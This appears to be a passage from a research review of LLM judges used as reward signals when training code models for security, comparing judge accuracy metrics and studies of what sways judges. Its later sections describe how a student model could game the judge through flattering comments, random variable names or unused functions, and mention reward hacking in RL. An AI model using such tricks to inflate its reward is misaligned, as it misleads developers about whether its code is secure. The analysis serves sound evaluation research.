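The reward includes a length term because a judge that checks only for weaknesses would presumably pass an empty program every time. Without some penalty, the student could raise its reward by writing less and less. The interaction term, the last part of the formula, makes the penalty stronger for programs that the judge labels secure.

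The table works out four cases, all with correct formatting.

| Program | r_vul | r_len | r_ast | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged secure, normal length | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Same program, judged insecure | 2 → 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| Judged secure, nearly empty | 2 | −2 | 0.1 | −4.4 | −3.4 |
| Judged secure, 40% shorter | 2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −1.8 | 0.7 |

The first two rows describe the same program, so the judge's yes-or-no answer alone changes the reward by 5.6 points. No other term has nearly as large an effect for a program of normal length. Going from no structural similarity to a perfect match adds 2 points if the judge labels the program secure, and nothing if it doesn't.

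GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a gap of 5.6 points does not produce a bigger update than a gap of 1 would. But when the judge's verdicts differ within a group, the larger gap makes the verdict outweigh the other reward terms. When the verdicts all agree, only the other terms can make the rewards differ. Suppose the judge passes four programs of normal length with similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Their rewards are 7.8, 7.6, 7.6 and 7.4, and their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This pushes the student strongly towards the program most like its old one. If the judge rejects all four, each gets 2 and the student learns nothing.

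The secure repair in the fourth row of the table is 40% shorter than the reference and earns 0.7, while an insecure program of normal length earns 2. The shorter program would earn at most 1.5, whatever its similarity. Some good repairs do shorten code, for example by replacing a hand-written routine with a well-tested library function, and this reward discourages them. Because r_len is negative for short programs, keeping more of the original structure also lowers their reward.

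Most security repairs add code, which the formula handles better. A new bounds check leaves the line it protects unchanged, so most of the reference's subtrees remain.

The reference, however, is the student's own earlier answer, which may be insecure or wrong. If the judge mistakenly passes an exact copy of it, the copy earns 8, the highest possible reward. The similarity and length terms are meant to protect functionality, but the reward is computed without running the program.

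In one of the paper's examples, the 7-billion-parameter student must write a C function that adds a slash to a string unless the string exceeds a size limit. Before training, the student copies the string with `strcpy`, which does not limit how much it copies. After training, it measures the string once and copies exactly that many characters. This is safer, though the old version had reserved enough memory and would overflow only if something lengthened the string while the function was running. Both versions also wrongly reject a string whose length equals the limit. A reward based on similarity to the old program does not encourage the student to correct this error.

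### What the students gained

Wu and colleagues measure success with the *effective safety rate*, which gives no credit for secure code that doesn't work:

ESR = (1/N) Σ f_i × s_i

Here N is the number of tasks, f_i scores how well program i works from 0 to 1, and s_i is 1 if the program is secure and 0 if not. A secure program that passes 80% of its functional tests contributes 0.8, and an insecure one contributes 0 no matter how well it works.

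The main student was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the same model as in SRCode. Averaged over CWEval and CyberSecEval, its safety rate rose from 47.57% to 54.03%, functionality fell from 57.25% to 56.31%, and effective safety rate rose from 32.45% to 35.82%. The last change is the "approximately 10%" improvement in the paper's abstract, a relative figure equivalent to 3.4 percentage points.

Most of that gain comes from CyberSecEval, where the effective safety rate went from 31.98% to 37.32%. That benchmark has no functional tests, so another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, graded how well the programs worked. On CWEval, which does run tests, the number of secure programs rose from 40 to 46 out of 119, but the effective safety rate rose only from 32.91% to 34.31%, equivalent to less than two fully working tasks.

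The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student improved by a similar amount, from 28.44% to 31.91%, and did better on CWEval, where the number of secure programs rose from 39 to 50. CodeLlama-7B, an older model from Meta, rose from 19.96% to 21.94% overall, but its effective safety rate on CWEval fell slightly.

These gains are modest, but two earlier methods made the same students worse. SafeCoder fine-tunes a model on examples of secure code, and ProSec trains it to prefer secure programs to insecure ones. Both cut the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's effective safety rate to about 20%, because so much of its code stopped working. The comparison is a little unfair to ProSec, since Wu's team had to train this student on data that ProSec's developers had made for CodeLlama. SecCoderX also did not reduce ordinary coding ability. On HumanEval+, a set of general programming problems, the student's first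 attempts succeeded 82.74% of the time, up from 79.88%.

Using a larger student model would have raised the effective safety rate more than the security training did. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which is from the same family but twice the size, has a rate of 41.83% without this training.

### What each part of the reward contributes

Wu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter student with one part of the reward removed at a time. The figures are percentages, averaged over the same two benchmarks.

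| Reward used in training | Safety | Functionality | Effective safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.57 | 57.25 | 32.45 |
| Full reward | 54.03 | 56.31 | 35.82 |
| Without the judge's verdict | 48.08 | 59.69 | 33.21 |
| Without length | 48.30 | 57.13 | 33.52 |
| Without similarity | 56.00 | 50.76 | 36.36 |
| Without format | 55.42 | 54.64 | 36.43 |

Without the judge's verdict, nearly all of the improvement in safety disappears. This is the best evidence that a judge can make many mistakes and still be useful for training a student model.

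More surprisingly, removing the length term lowered safety by almost 6 points and barely changed functionality. If the term mainly kept the student from writing empty programs, removing it should have raised safety and ruined functionality. Wu's team suspect that without the length term the student explores too many kinds of program and doesn't settle on small repairs. The similarity term may also have been enough to prevent empty programs, but that is hard to tell without knowing what was left of the interaction term in that run.

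Removing the similarity term or the format term slightly raised the effective safety rate, so the full reward was not the best one tested on the paper's own main measure. These differences of about half a point may well be chance. The student trained without the verdict was rewarded only for length and format, yet it scored 2.4 points higher on functionality than the untrained model, which gives a rough idea of how much the scores can move.

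Similarity does seem to protect functionality, which fell by 5.6 points without it. On CWEval it fell by 9 points, but the loss came from programs that were insecure anyway, so it did not lower the effective safety rate. The loss still matters to some users, such as those who plan to have an expert fix the security flaws and would rather start from a program that works.

### A large teacher or a small judge

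A small judge is useful mainly because training requires so many verdicts. SecCoderX goes through its tasks five times and samples ten programs per task each time, which requires up to 1.2 million verdicts for a single student. GPT-4.1 wrote only 37,000 audits, and the judge trained on them scored programs for three different students. At 16 bits per parameter, the judge needs about 16 GB of memory, so it fits on one ordinary data-centre GPU.

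Scoring with a large teacher is practical when there are few tasks, and Quan and colleagues had fewer than 2,500 for reinforcement learning. Their teacher also marks individual tokens, which SecCoderX's judge does not do. A developer who uses a large model directly can replace it when a better one comes out, while a developer who uses a small judge needs new audits and has to train the judge again.

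The small judge may also pick up its teacher's mistakes, though the clearest evidence comes from general writing, not security. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained 7-billion-parameter judges on verdicts and comments from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, then tested them on pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse one. The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts and comments chose the better answer 18.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the judge trained on GPT-3.5's.

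Liu and colleagues then kept only the training examples on which both teachers had given the same verdict. The judges still differed, at 18.0% and 23.0%, so some of the bias must have come from the written comments. Similarly, SecCoderX takes its verdicts from the datasets but its reasoning from GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 tends to treat a certain kind of check as sufficient, the judge may learn to do the same. Practice on R2Vul can correct this tendency only if the dataset has samples where it leads to a wrong verdict.

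Reward hacking is a risk with either kind of scorer. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* found that reported security progress can diverge from results on held-out tests during reinforcement learning. A practical advantage of the small judge here is that Wu and colleagues released it, so other researchers can run the exact model used to train the students on as many programs as they like and count its mistakes.

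## How accurately large models recognise vulnerable code

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires code already labelled as vulnerable or harmless. Most test sets take their labels from the history of open-source projects. When developers fix a vulnerability in a function, the test set includes the original version as vulnerable and can include the fixed version as harmless. Researchers then compare the judge's verdict on each function with its label.

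Pairing each vulnerable function with its fix makes the test harder. PrimeVul's paired test set has 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their 435 fixes. The two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text, according to *VulTriage* (2026). A judge can't tell them apart by recognising a risky project or a careless coding style, because both versions share those traits. It has to notice the few lines that changed, like the missing half of program B's check.

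### Why F1 rewards alarms

Suppose a test has 100 vulnerable functions and 100 harmless ones, and a judge flags 80 of the vulnerable ones and 60 of the harmless ones. Its recall is 80/100, or 80%. Its precision is 80/140, or 57%, because 80 of its 140 alarms are correct. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 66.7%

That is also the F1 of a judge that flags all 200 functions without reading them.

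Youden's index, J, distinguishes these two judges. It equals 1 minus the false accept rate minus the false reject rate. The first judge accepts 20% of the vulnerable functions and rejects 60% of the harmless ones, so its J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2. The judge that flags everything has no false accepts but rejects every harmless function, so its J is 0. J also equals the share of vulnerable functions a judge flags minus the share of harmless functions it flags, which is 80% − 60% for the first judge.

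*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) shows that a judge that ignores the code and flags each function with probability p has an F1 of 2p/(1 + 2p) on a balanced test. As p rises from 0.5 to 1, F1 rises from 50% to 66.7%, while Youden's J stays at zero.

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on six sets of code pairs. F1 correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions as vulnerable (rank correlation 0.86), but hardly at all with the share of pairs it got right (0.16).

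### The SecCoderX comparison in terms of J

Wu and colleagues also ran larger models on the four test sets they used for their 8-billion-parameter judge. Besides PrimeVul, these are SVEN, with code in seven languages, ProSec, with 6,668 samples of synthesised code in five, and R2Vul, whose test samples cover 256 CWE categories. They report precision, recall and F1 but not J. The false accept rate is 1 minus recall, and on a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless samples, the false reject rate follows from precision and recall:

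false reject rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The formula works because a judge raises (1 − precision)/precision false alarms for every correct alarm. It gives the share of harmless code that the judge rejects only when there are as many harmless samples as vulnerable ones.

Wu and colleagues give the size of each test set but not how many samples are vulnerable. Their recall figures correspond to whole numbers of samples if half of the PrimeVul, SVEN and ProSec samples are vulnerable, along with 906 of the 1,838 in R2Vul. Those splits are balanced enough for the conversion to J. In the table, F1 is the paper's own figure, as a percentage, and the J in brackets is calculated here from the paper's precision and recall.

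| Judge | PrimeVul | SVEN | ProSec | R2Vul | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9 (0.11) | 70.9 (0.32) | 69.9 (0.25) | 64.6 (0.26) | 66.3 (0.24) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.2 (0.06) | 66.2 (0.08) | 65.9 (0.01) | 64.1 (0.06) | 65.1 (0.05) |
| R2Vul 7B | 59.7 (−0.01) | 63.6 (0.04) | 64.7 (0.06) | 78.8 (0.55) | 66.7 (0.16) |
| SecCoderX 8B judge | 62.0 (0.01) | 68.6 (0.23) | 69.3 (0.21) | 71.8 (0.44) | 67.9 (0.22) |
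| Qwen3-8B, before training | 41.4 (0.00) | 65.1 (0.31) | 69.1 (0.31) | 55.3 (0.25) | 57.7 (0.22) |

The 8B judge has the highest average F1, but its average J is 0.22 and GPT-4.1's is 0.24, too close to separate the two. On PrimeVul, with 435 functions of each kind, the sampling error of J is roughly ±0.05, so the 8B judge's 0.01 is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4.1's 0.11 probably reflects a small but real ability to tell the versions apart.

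Gemini-2.5-Flash is the clearest example of a model that has a respectable F1 but barely distinguishes vulnerable code from secure code. On ProSec, it flagged 95% of the vulnerable programs and about 94% of the secure ones.

R2Vul 7B, a detector from the developers of the R2Vul dataset, has a J of 0.55 on that dataset's test set and no more than 0.06 on any other. The SecCoderX judge was also trained on R2Vul and gets its best result there too. Training on R2Vul seems to help mainly on code from the same source.

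Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that Wu and colleagues' training did not improve Qwen3-8B's average J. It cut false accepts from 44% to 19% but raised false rejects from 34% to 59%. With R2Vul excluded, average J fell from 0.21 to 0.15. These comparisons are slightly unfair to the trained judge, because a judge that flags most code has less room to treat vulnerable and harmless code differently, and a developer might gladly accept more false rejects in exchange for fewer false accepts. Even so, most of the ten-point rise in average F1 seems to come from the trained judge flagging more code, as it clearly did on PrimeVul.

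These figures also come from favourable conditions, because every judge in the table received SecCoderX's hint about which CWE to look for, except R2Vul 7B, which used its own prompt.

### Newer models with one prompt per function

Cichoń and Dmitruk published results in September 2026 for several models newer than GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which date from 2025. They showed each model one function at a time and asked whether it had a memory-safety or security vulnerability, without naming a CWE. Each model answered three times per function, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows results for five of the models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. All columns except J are percentages.

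| Model | Flagged only the vulnerable version | Flagged both | Flagged neither | Flagged only the fix | J | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 0.217 | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 0.158 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 0.095 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.092 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 0.068 | 52.4 |

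Here, J is the share of pairs in which the model flagged only the vulnerable version, minus the share in which it flagged only the fixed version. Cichoń and Dmitruk call this the net score. Pairs with the same verdict on both versions cancel out because they add equally to the flags on vulnerable code and on fixed code.

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table and one of the lowest values of J, because it labelled both versions vulnerable in 82% of the pairs. As a reward, it would reject most programs, secure or not. Qwen3-Coder tends to make the opposite error, and labelled both versions secure in 45% of the pairs. SRCode's teacher comes from the same Qwen3-Coder series and may be the same model, though Cichoń and Dmitruk do not give its size. If the teacher makes the same error as frequently, it would often miss the vulnerability that should trigger the penalty.

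Large models did only slightly better than a small one. Averaged over all six sets of pairs, J was 0.114 for both Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 and 0.090 for Qwen3-8B. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 open models with up to 36 billion parameters. On the 1,000 pairs, J was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 37 of the 68 models in total. The case for using a larger model as a security judge is therefore weak if the model is given only a function and one prompt.

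Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model by September 2026, so newer models may do better on this test. Results also depend on the prompt, and the study used only one. The public test sets are older than the models, which may have seen some of the answers in training. That would normally raise the scores, so even the low ones may overstate how well the models recognise vulnerable code.

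### Why one function is hard to judge

Judges' errors are partly due to the test, because whether a function is vulnerable often depends on code that the judge cannot see. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) gives the example of a TensorFlow Lite function that divides by a parameter called `num_splits`. The program crashes if the parameter is zero. This can't happen if every caller checks for zero first, but the function's code doesn't show whether they do. Likewise, the unchecked `get_value` is harmless as long as every caller checks the index.

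Risse and colleagues found that more than 90% of the functions they examined in popular datasets could not be classified as vulnerable or safe without further context. The origin of a function's data matters as much as its callers, because an index read from a network packet is more dangerous than a constant in the program.

Missing context can also make a fix look unimportant. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes a fix that looks like a routine defensive check when only the function is visible. The flaw involved other functions and the timing of concurrent operations, so a judge had little reason to suspect the unpatched version.

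However, a judge may not need to see the callers when it scores a student's code, because the student has usually written a new function that nothing calls yet. It is reasonable to expect that function to check its own inputs. A judge that applies this standard would flag a function that a dataset labels harmless only because its callers check the inputs. This would lower the judge's J on the dataset, although the verdict might be the right one for training the student. Instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, a judge could state the conditions under which a function would be unsafe, as in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026). A reward would still have to turn those conditions into a number.

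This defence explains why a judge might flag harmless code, but not why the judge gives the same verdict after a check is added. Training depends on the judge detecting that difference, because the student's programs for one task often differ only by a check or two.

Large models' mistakes seem to come mainly from how they reason about code, rather than from misreading it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had deepseek-chat audit 30 PrimeVul pairs step by step, and it judged both versions correctly in 10. Its statements about individual lines were almost always right, but it failed to consider some things and weighed what it had seen badly. Adding correct facts from a static analyser raised the score only to 11 pairs. Presenting those facts as a checklist lowered it to 5 or 6, because the model tended to declare a function safe once it had worked through the list.

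Cichoń and Dmitruk found weak evidence that models' internal activations contain more information about vulnerabilities than their verdicts do. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of open models as those models read code. For pairs of vulnerable and fixed code of nearly equal length, the classifier typically ranked the vulnerable version as more suspicious 78% of the time. Six models' own verdicts, scored the same way but on all pairs, achieved 50% to 57%. However, the classifier probably relied on code that fixes add, because its score fell to about 55% when the fix made the function shorter. It may therefore recognise typical patches rather than vulnerabilities.

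### How much the labels are to blame

A dataset that labels every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable will include functions that had nothing to do with the flaw. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a fix to the compression library zstd that changed four functions. The dataset BigVul labels all four as vulnerable, but three of the changes only added debugging messages.

To find wrong labels, Zhang and Chen had Claude Opus 5.0 rebuild old versions of the software and try to trigger the flaws. The model worked as an agent that could run commands, read the results and try again. It checked 35,849 functions labelled "vulnerable". In BigVul, 43% of these labels turned out to be wrong. In PrimeVul, the agent confirmed a defect in 92% of the functions and overturned the label in only 1.5%. Nearly all of the rest were undecided. Two of the researchers then judged a sample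 of the cases without knowing the agent's verdicts, and agreed with at least 90% of them in every group.

Wrong labels on vulnerable functions cannot explain a J near zero on PrimeVul, because a perfect judge would still have a J of about 0.92 even if all of the unconfirmed functions were harmless. The labels on the fixes are less certain, because the audit did not check them systematically and counted a defect as confirmed even if the fixed version still had it. When the fixed version still has the defect, the test marks a judge wrong for correctly flagging both versions.

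PrimeVul is also an unrepresentative sample of software. According to *SBVUL* (2026), three projects (TensorFlow, the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim) supplied 43% of the 414 test pairs whose source code could still be retrieved. Functions from these mature systems are unlike the short, self-contained programs that a student writes. ProSec's synthesised code is probably a closer match. On that code, with the CWE named, the 8B judge had a J of 0.21 and GPT-4.1 had a J of 0.25.

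### Models that can search and test

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and the public evidence that current models can exploit flaws is much stronger than the evidence that they can find them. This difference helps reconcile the results above with the models' reputation as hackers. Anthropic reported, for example, that Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations in April 2026, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

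Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI had no comparable benchmark for finding flaws on which the best models still had much room to improve. In records from 21 organisations, serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for searches for vulnerabilities at the time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. In curl, a heavily audited networking library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

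Two security companies tested whether other models could find the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and came to opposite conclusions. In AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight models, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system when given only the relevant code. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, no model found the flaws when pointed to the right file, and none found them reliably when pointed to the right function. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* lists Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 among the models Semgrep tested.

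Semgrep attributes the difference to AISLE's prompts, which it says described how the flaw worked. AISLE's models also raised many false alarms. According to a comment on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos*, they made 18 correct detections out of 18 but also raised 12 false alarms out of 18. If those counts are right, J is only 1 − 12/18, or 0.33, despite the perfect detection rate. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, so their results deserve some caution.

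Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious, partly because the model can write an exploit and test whether it works. A judge that returns a verdict from a single prompt cannot do this, so the single-prompt results from SecCoderX's comparison and from Cichoń and Dmitruk are the ones that apply to the judges in SRCode and SecCoderX. The Mythos results show what might be possible if the judge could run the student's program.

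Using an agent to judge a student model's code would be expensive. The audit by Zhang and Chen cost $60,000, or roughly $1.70 per function, and took about 20 minutes of agent time for each. At the same rate, the 1.2 million verdicts for one SecCoderX student would cost about $2 million and take 400,000 hours of agent time. A student's short program should be easier to run than an old version of the Linux kernel, but the agent in the audit could see the official fix and a description of the flaw, which a judge would not have.

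## Features of code that sway a judge without changing what it does

A judge that answers from a single prompt reads a program without running it. Some of what it reads, such as comments, variable names and functions that nothing calls, has no effect on how the program behaves. If these details change the verdict, two programs that do the same thing can earn different rewards. Most of the evidence for this concerns verdicts on whether code is correct, though a few studies measure it for security verdicts.

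### Six changes that leave the program's behaviour alone

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested six judges on beginners' competition problems. They used 200 problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each. After removing the original comments, they asked the judges whether each program did what the task required. They then made six changes to the code, one at a time, and asked again.

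The table shows the results for GPT-4o on the Python programs. The first two columns of figures are percentages, and J follows from them.

| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 0.48 |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 0.43 |
| A comment that an expert wrote the code | 84.6 | 39.2 | 0.45 |
| A comment that a beginner wrote the code | 79.6 | 29.0 | 0.51 |
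| Two or three comments that misdescribe the code | 60.5 | 17.5 | 0.43 |
| 24 random letters in place of each variable name | 87.3 | 44.6 | 0.43 |
| An extra function that the program never calls | 77.7 | 32.8 | 0.45 |

Adding the comment "correct code" raised GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs from 84.7% to 92.2% and lowered its accuracy on wrong ones from 63.1% to 51.0%. GPT-4o accepted about 74 of the 200 wrong programs without the comment and 98 with it.

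Comments that misdescribed the code had an even larger effect in the opposite direction, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs to 60.5%. In one example from the paper, a judge based its reasoning on the false description and rejected a correct program.

The other judges were mostly biased in the same directions. The "correct code" comment made every judge more lenient in every language, and the comment about a beginner nearly always made them stricter. Random variable names made them more lenient in 80% of cases, even though such names make code harder for people to read. A single unused function and the comment about an expert each had a small, inconsistent effect.

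Adding several unused functions had a clearer effect. Eight of them made the Python programs more than five times as long and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's false accepts from 36.5% to 53.4%. Gemini was also more lenient with long random names than with short ones. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may treat long names as a sign of sophistication, but the experiment does not test this.

GPT-4o's J stays between 0.43 and 0.51 throughout the table, so these changes mainly affected how willing it was to accept code and had much less effect on its ability to tell correct code from wrong code. The "correct code" comment helped Llama-3.1-70B, a very strict judge. It raised the share of correct Python programs the model accepted from 49.0% to 83.3%. False accepts also rose, from 16.5% to 41.9%, but J increased from 0.33 to 0.41.

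A stable J is less reassuring in training, because Moon and colleagues added the same kind of comment to every program, correct or not, while a student's programs differ from one another. If two versions of `get_value` both leave the index unchecked, but only one has a comment claiming the index is safe, the comment could decide which one gets the reward.

Larger judges were not reliably steadier than smaller ones. The false descriptions changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1. For Llama-3.1, accuracy changed by 19.1 points in the 70-billion-parameter model and 11.7 in the 8-billion-parameter model. This is partly because the smallest judge accepted only 12% of the correct Python programs to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to change. But the "correct code" comment affected the smaller Llama model more than the larger one.

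Moon and colleagues also had Gemini write test cases and work through each program with them before giving a verdict. Gemini did not run the tests. With this prompt, the "correct code" comment still raised false accepts from 30.3% to 37.0%, compared with 36.5% to 48.2% under the ordinary prompt. The test cases helped more against false descriptions, but Gemini's accuracy on unchanged programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

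Ordinary rewriting may also change a verdict. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, rewrote 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo had accepted, without changing their behaviour. For example, they turned `for` loops into `while` loops or swapped two independent lines. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. The rewriting may not explain all of these reversals, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same code and the study reports no second verdict on the unchanged functions.

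All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and it is unclear how much a comment would sway the strongest current models. Some later reasoning models still depended heavily on names, at least in a related task. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) tested models on working out the types of functions, meaning what kind of data goes in and comes out. After renaming, OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of its accuracy and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 62%, the best scores the paper lists among the leading models.

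### What the student controls

A student can produce every feature that Moon and colleagues changed, including comments, names and extra functions, so training could teach it to use whichever ones raise its reward. Developers can remove comments before judging, but names are harder to handle because the judge also needs them to understand the code.

The student cannot control the judge's instructions, the order in which the judge sees two programs, or any notes the developer attaches to them. These can still distort the scores, but the student cannot learn to exploit them by writing different code.

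A fixed instruction applies to every program, so it tends to make the judge stricter or more lenient on all of them. In GRPO, this matters most when it gives every program in a group the same verdict, which leaves the model nothing to learn from that group. A comment that appears in only some of the programs can instead lead the judge to reward them differently even when they behave the same.

The student's program becomes part of the judge's prompt, so the student can claim in a comment that its code is a corrected version, even though it cannot add this claim to the judge's instructions.

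### Notes attached to the programs

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested cues of this second kind. They asked judges to choose the better answer in 5,352 pairs, each with one good and one bad answer to a coding task. The tasks were writing code, repairing it and predicting the correct output for a test. In each biased condition, the prompt also contained a short note about the two answers that was unrelated to which was right, such as a note that the first was a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft.

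The table shows the accuracy of one judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on the code-writing task. The note always described the first answer in the same way, so a judge unaffected by it would score about the same with or without it.

| Note about the first answer | Accuracy when the first answer is right | Accuracy when the second answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 44.3 |
| Has a confident, constructive tone | 92.6 | 8.4 |
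| Is a refined revision | 86.9 | 16.8 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1 | 23.9 |
| Comes from the judge's own model family | 63.5 | 46.2 |
| Is long and highly detailed | 30.4 | 72.1 |

With the note about tone, this judge chose the first answer about 92% of the time, whether that answer was right or wrong, so its choice hardly depended on the code. The note about length pushed it towards the second answer, so it apparently treated a long answer as a worse one. Gemini did the reverse when Moon and colleagues lengthened the code itself, which suggests that describing a feature to a judge can have a different effect from adding that feature to the code.

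Some of these notes would be reasonable evidence if they were true. A human reviewer who learned that one program was a corrected version of the other might well prefer the corrected one before reading either. There is less justification for relying on the note about tone, because tone has nothing to do with whether code works.

The effects were smaller for Qwen3-4B, but its results are less certain because it gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases. Zhao and colleagues also tested an unspecified version of GPT, but only with the right answer first. On the code-writing task, the note about tone raised the model's accuracy from 80.0% to 88.9%, and the note about length lowered it to 70.0%. On the test-output task, a note about rich formatting and trivia lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%. The increases may only reflect a preference for whichever answer had the flattering note. Repeating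 the test with the right answer second would have shown whether they do.

Repeating the question does not reveal this kind of error. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict twice on 58.6% of the code-writing pairs. With the note about tone, it did so on 86.1%, because it was following the note.

The top row of the table also shows that order alone affected the judge, which did better when the right answer came first. Qwen3-4B had the opposite tendency. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), order accounted for accuracy gaps of 8% to 24% among commercial and other outside models, and 10% to 45% among models trained as judges. Accuracy in that study meant agreement with developers' preferences, and the developers could have preferred code that was wrong. SRCode and SecCoderX avoid order effects by scoring each program separately.

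### Judges that reject correct code when asked to explain

Even a neutral request can change a judge's verdicts. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five judges correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 programming tasks, using three prompts. In the first, they asked only whether the code met the requirement. In the second, they also asked for an explanation, and in the third, they asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

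On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4o falsely rejected 26.2% of the correct programs under the first prompt, 58.5% under the second and 73.2% under the third. On MBPP, another set of short problems, its false rejects rose from 35.9% under the first prompt to 87.9% under the third. The longer prompts eliminated its false accepts on HumanEval, but there were only four under the first prompt. Its J on HumanEval fell from 0.71 to 0.27, so it became worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones as well as stricter.

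Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest of the five judges, changed much less. On HumanEval, its false reject rate rose from 26.2% to 36.0% and its false accept rate fell from 2.4% to 0.6%. On MBPP, however, it rejected more than half of the correct programs under every prompt. Mistral Small became more lenient on HumanEval when it had to explain its answer, and stricter when it also had to supply a fix. A developer therefore cannot assume that a prompt change will affect different judges in the same way.

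Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so these results do not show that reasoning makes judges worse. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation came too late to inform the verdict. Just asking for an explanation seems to have affected the verdict. The third prompt may also have made a no more likely, because only a no called for further work. SecCoderX's judge reasons before it gives a verdict, and SRCode's teacher gives no explanation, so neither matches the prompts that did the most harm.

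The judges' reasons for rejecting correct code are relevant to security, though. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of them. In nearly half, the judge claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without an example that would make it fail. In another 14.1%, the judge relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, and in 13.2% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as using `<` where the code needed `<=`. A security judge is prone to the same errors, because there is nearly always one more check that a program could have made.

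GPT-4o's false accept rate was 2.4% in Jin and Chen's study on HumanEval and 36.9% on Moon and colleagues' Python programs. The studies used different prompts, but much of the gap probably comes from differences between the wrong programs. Jin and Chen's were short, familiar functions with planted bugs, while Moon and colleagues' were real attempts that had failed. A student model's mistakes are probably more like the real attempts.

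### When the student and the judge belong to the same family

SRCode and SecCoderX both use a Qwen model to judge Qwen students. If models favour code from their own family, some of the student's reward could come from familiarity.

The clearest measurement for code found that judges showed little favouritism toward their own work. Crupi and colleagues had eight models write functions and judge one another's work, and checked the functions with tests. They measured how much each judge overrated code as the share of functions it accepted minus the share that passed the tests. GPT-4-turbo overrated its own Java functions by 41 percentage points and GPT-3.5's by 35, compared with 19 to 30 for functions from other model families. Its preference for its own code was statistically significant, but the effect size was negligible. None of the other judges significantly preferred their own code, and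 DeepSeek Coder 33B overrated its own Java functions less than those of any other model.

All eight judges underrated human-written code, GPT-4-turbo by 47 points in Java. This gap alone doesn't show a strong preference for machine-written code, because the human functions were reference solutions that all passed the tests, so a judge could only underrate them. A fairer comparison is among correct Java functions, where GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written ones and 28% overall. Part of that difference could still come from difficulty, because the models' correct functions were probably solutions to the easier problems.

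*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how large judges rated smaller models from their own family. The large Gemma judge preferred the small Gemma model's output 3.8% more often than the other judges did, and the figure for Llama was 2.6%. The large Qwen judge was 2.8% less favourable to the small Qwen model than the others were. These results are mildly reassuring for SRCode and SecCoderX, although writing about stories is very different from auditing C.

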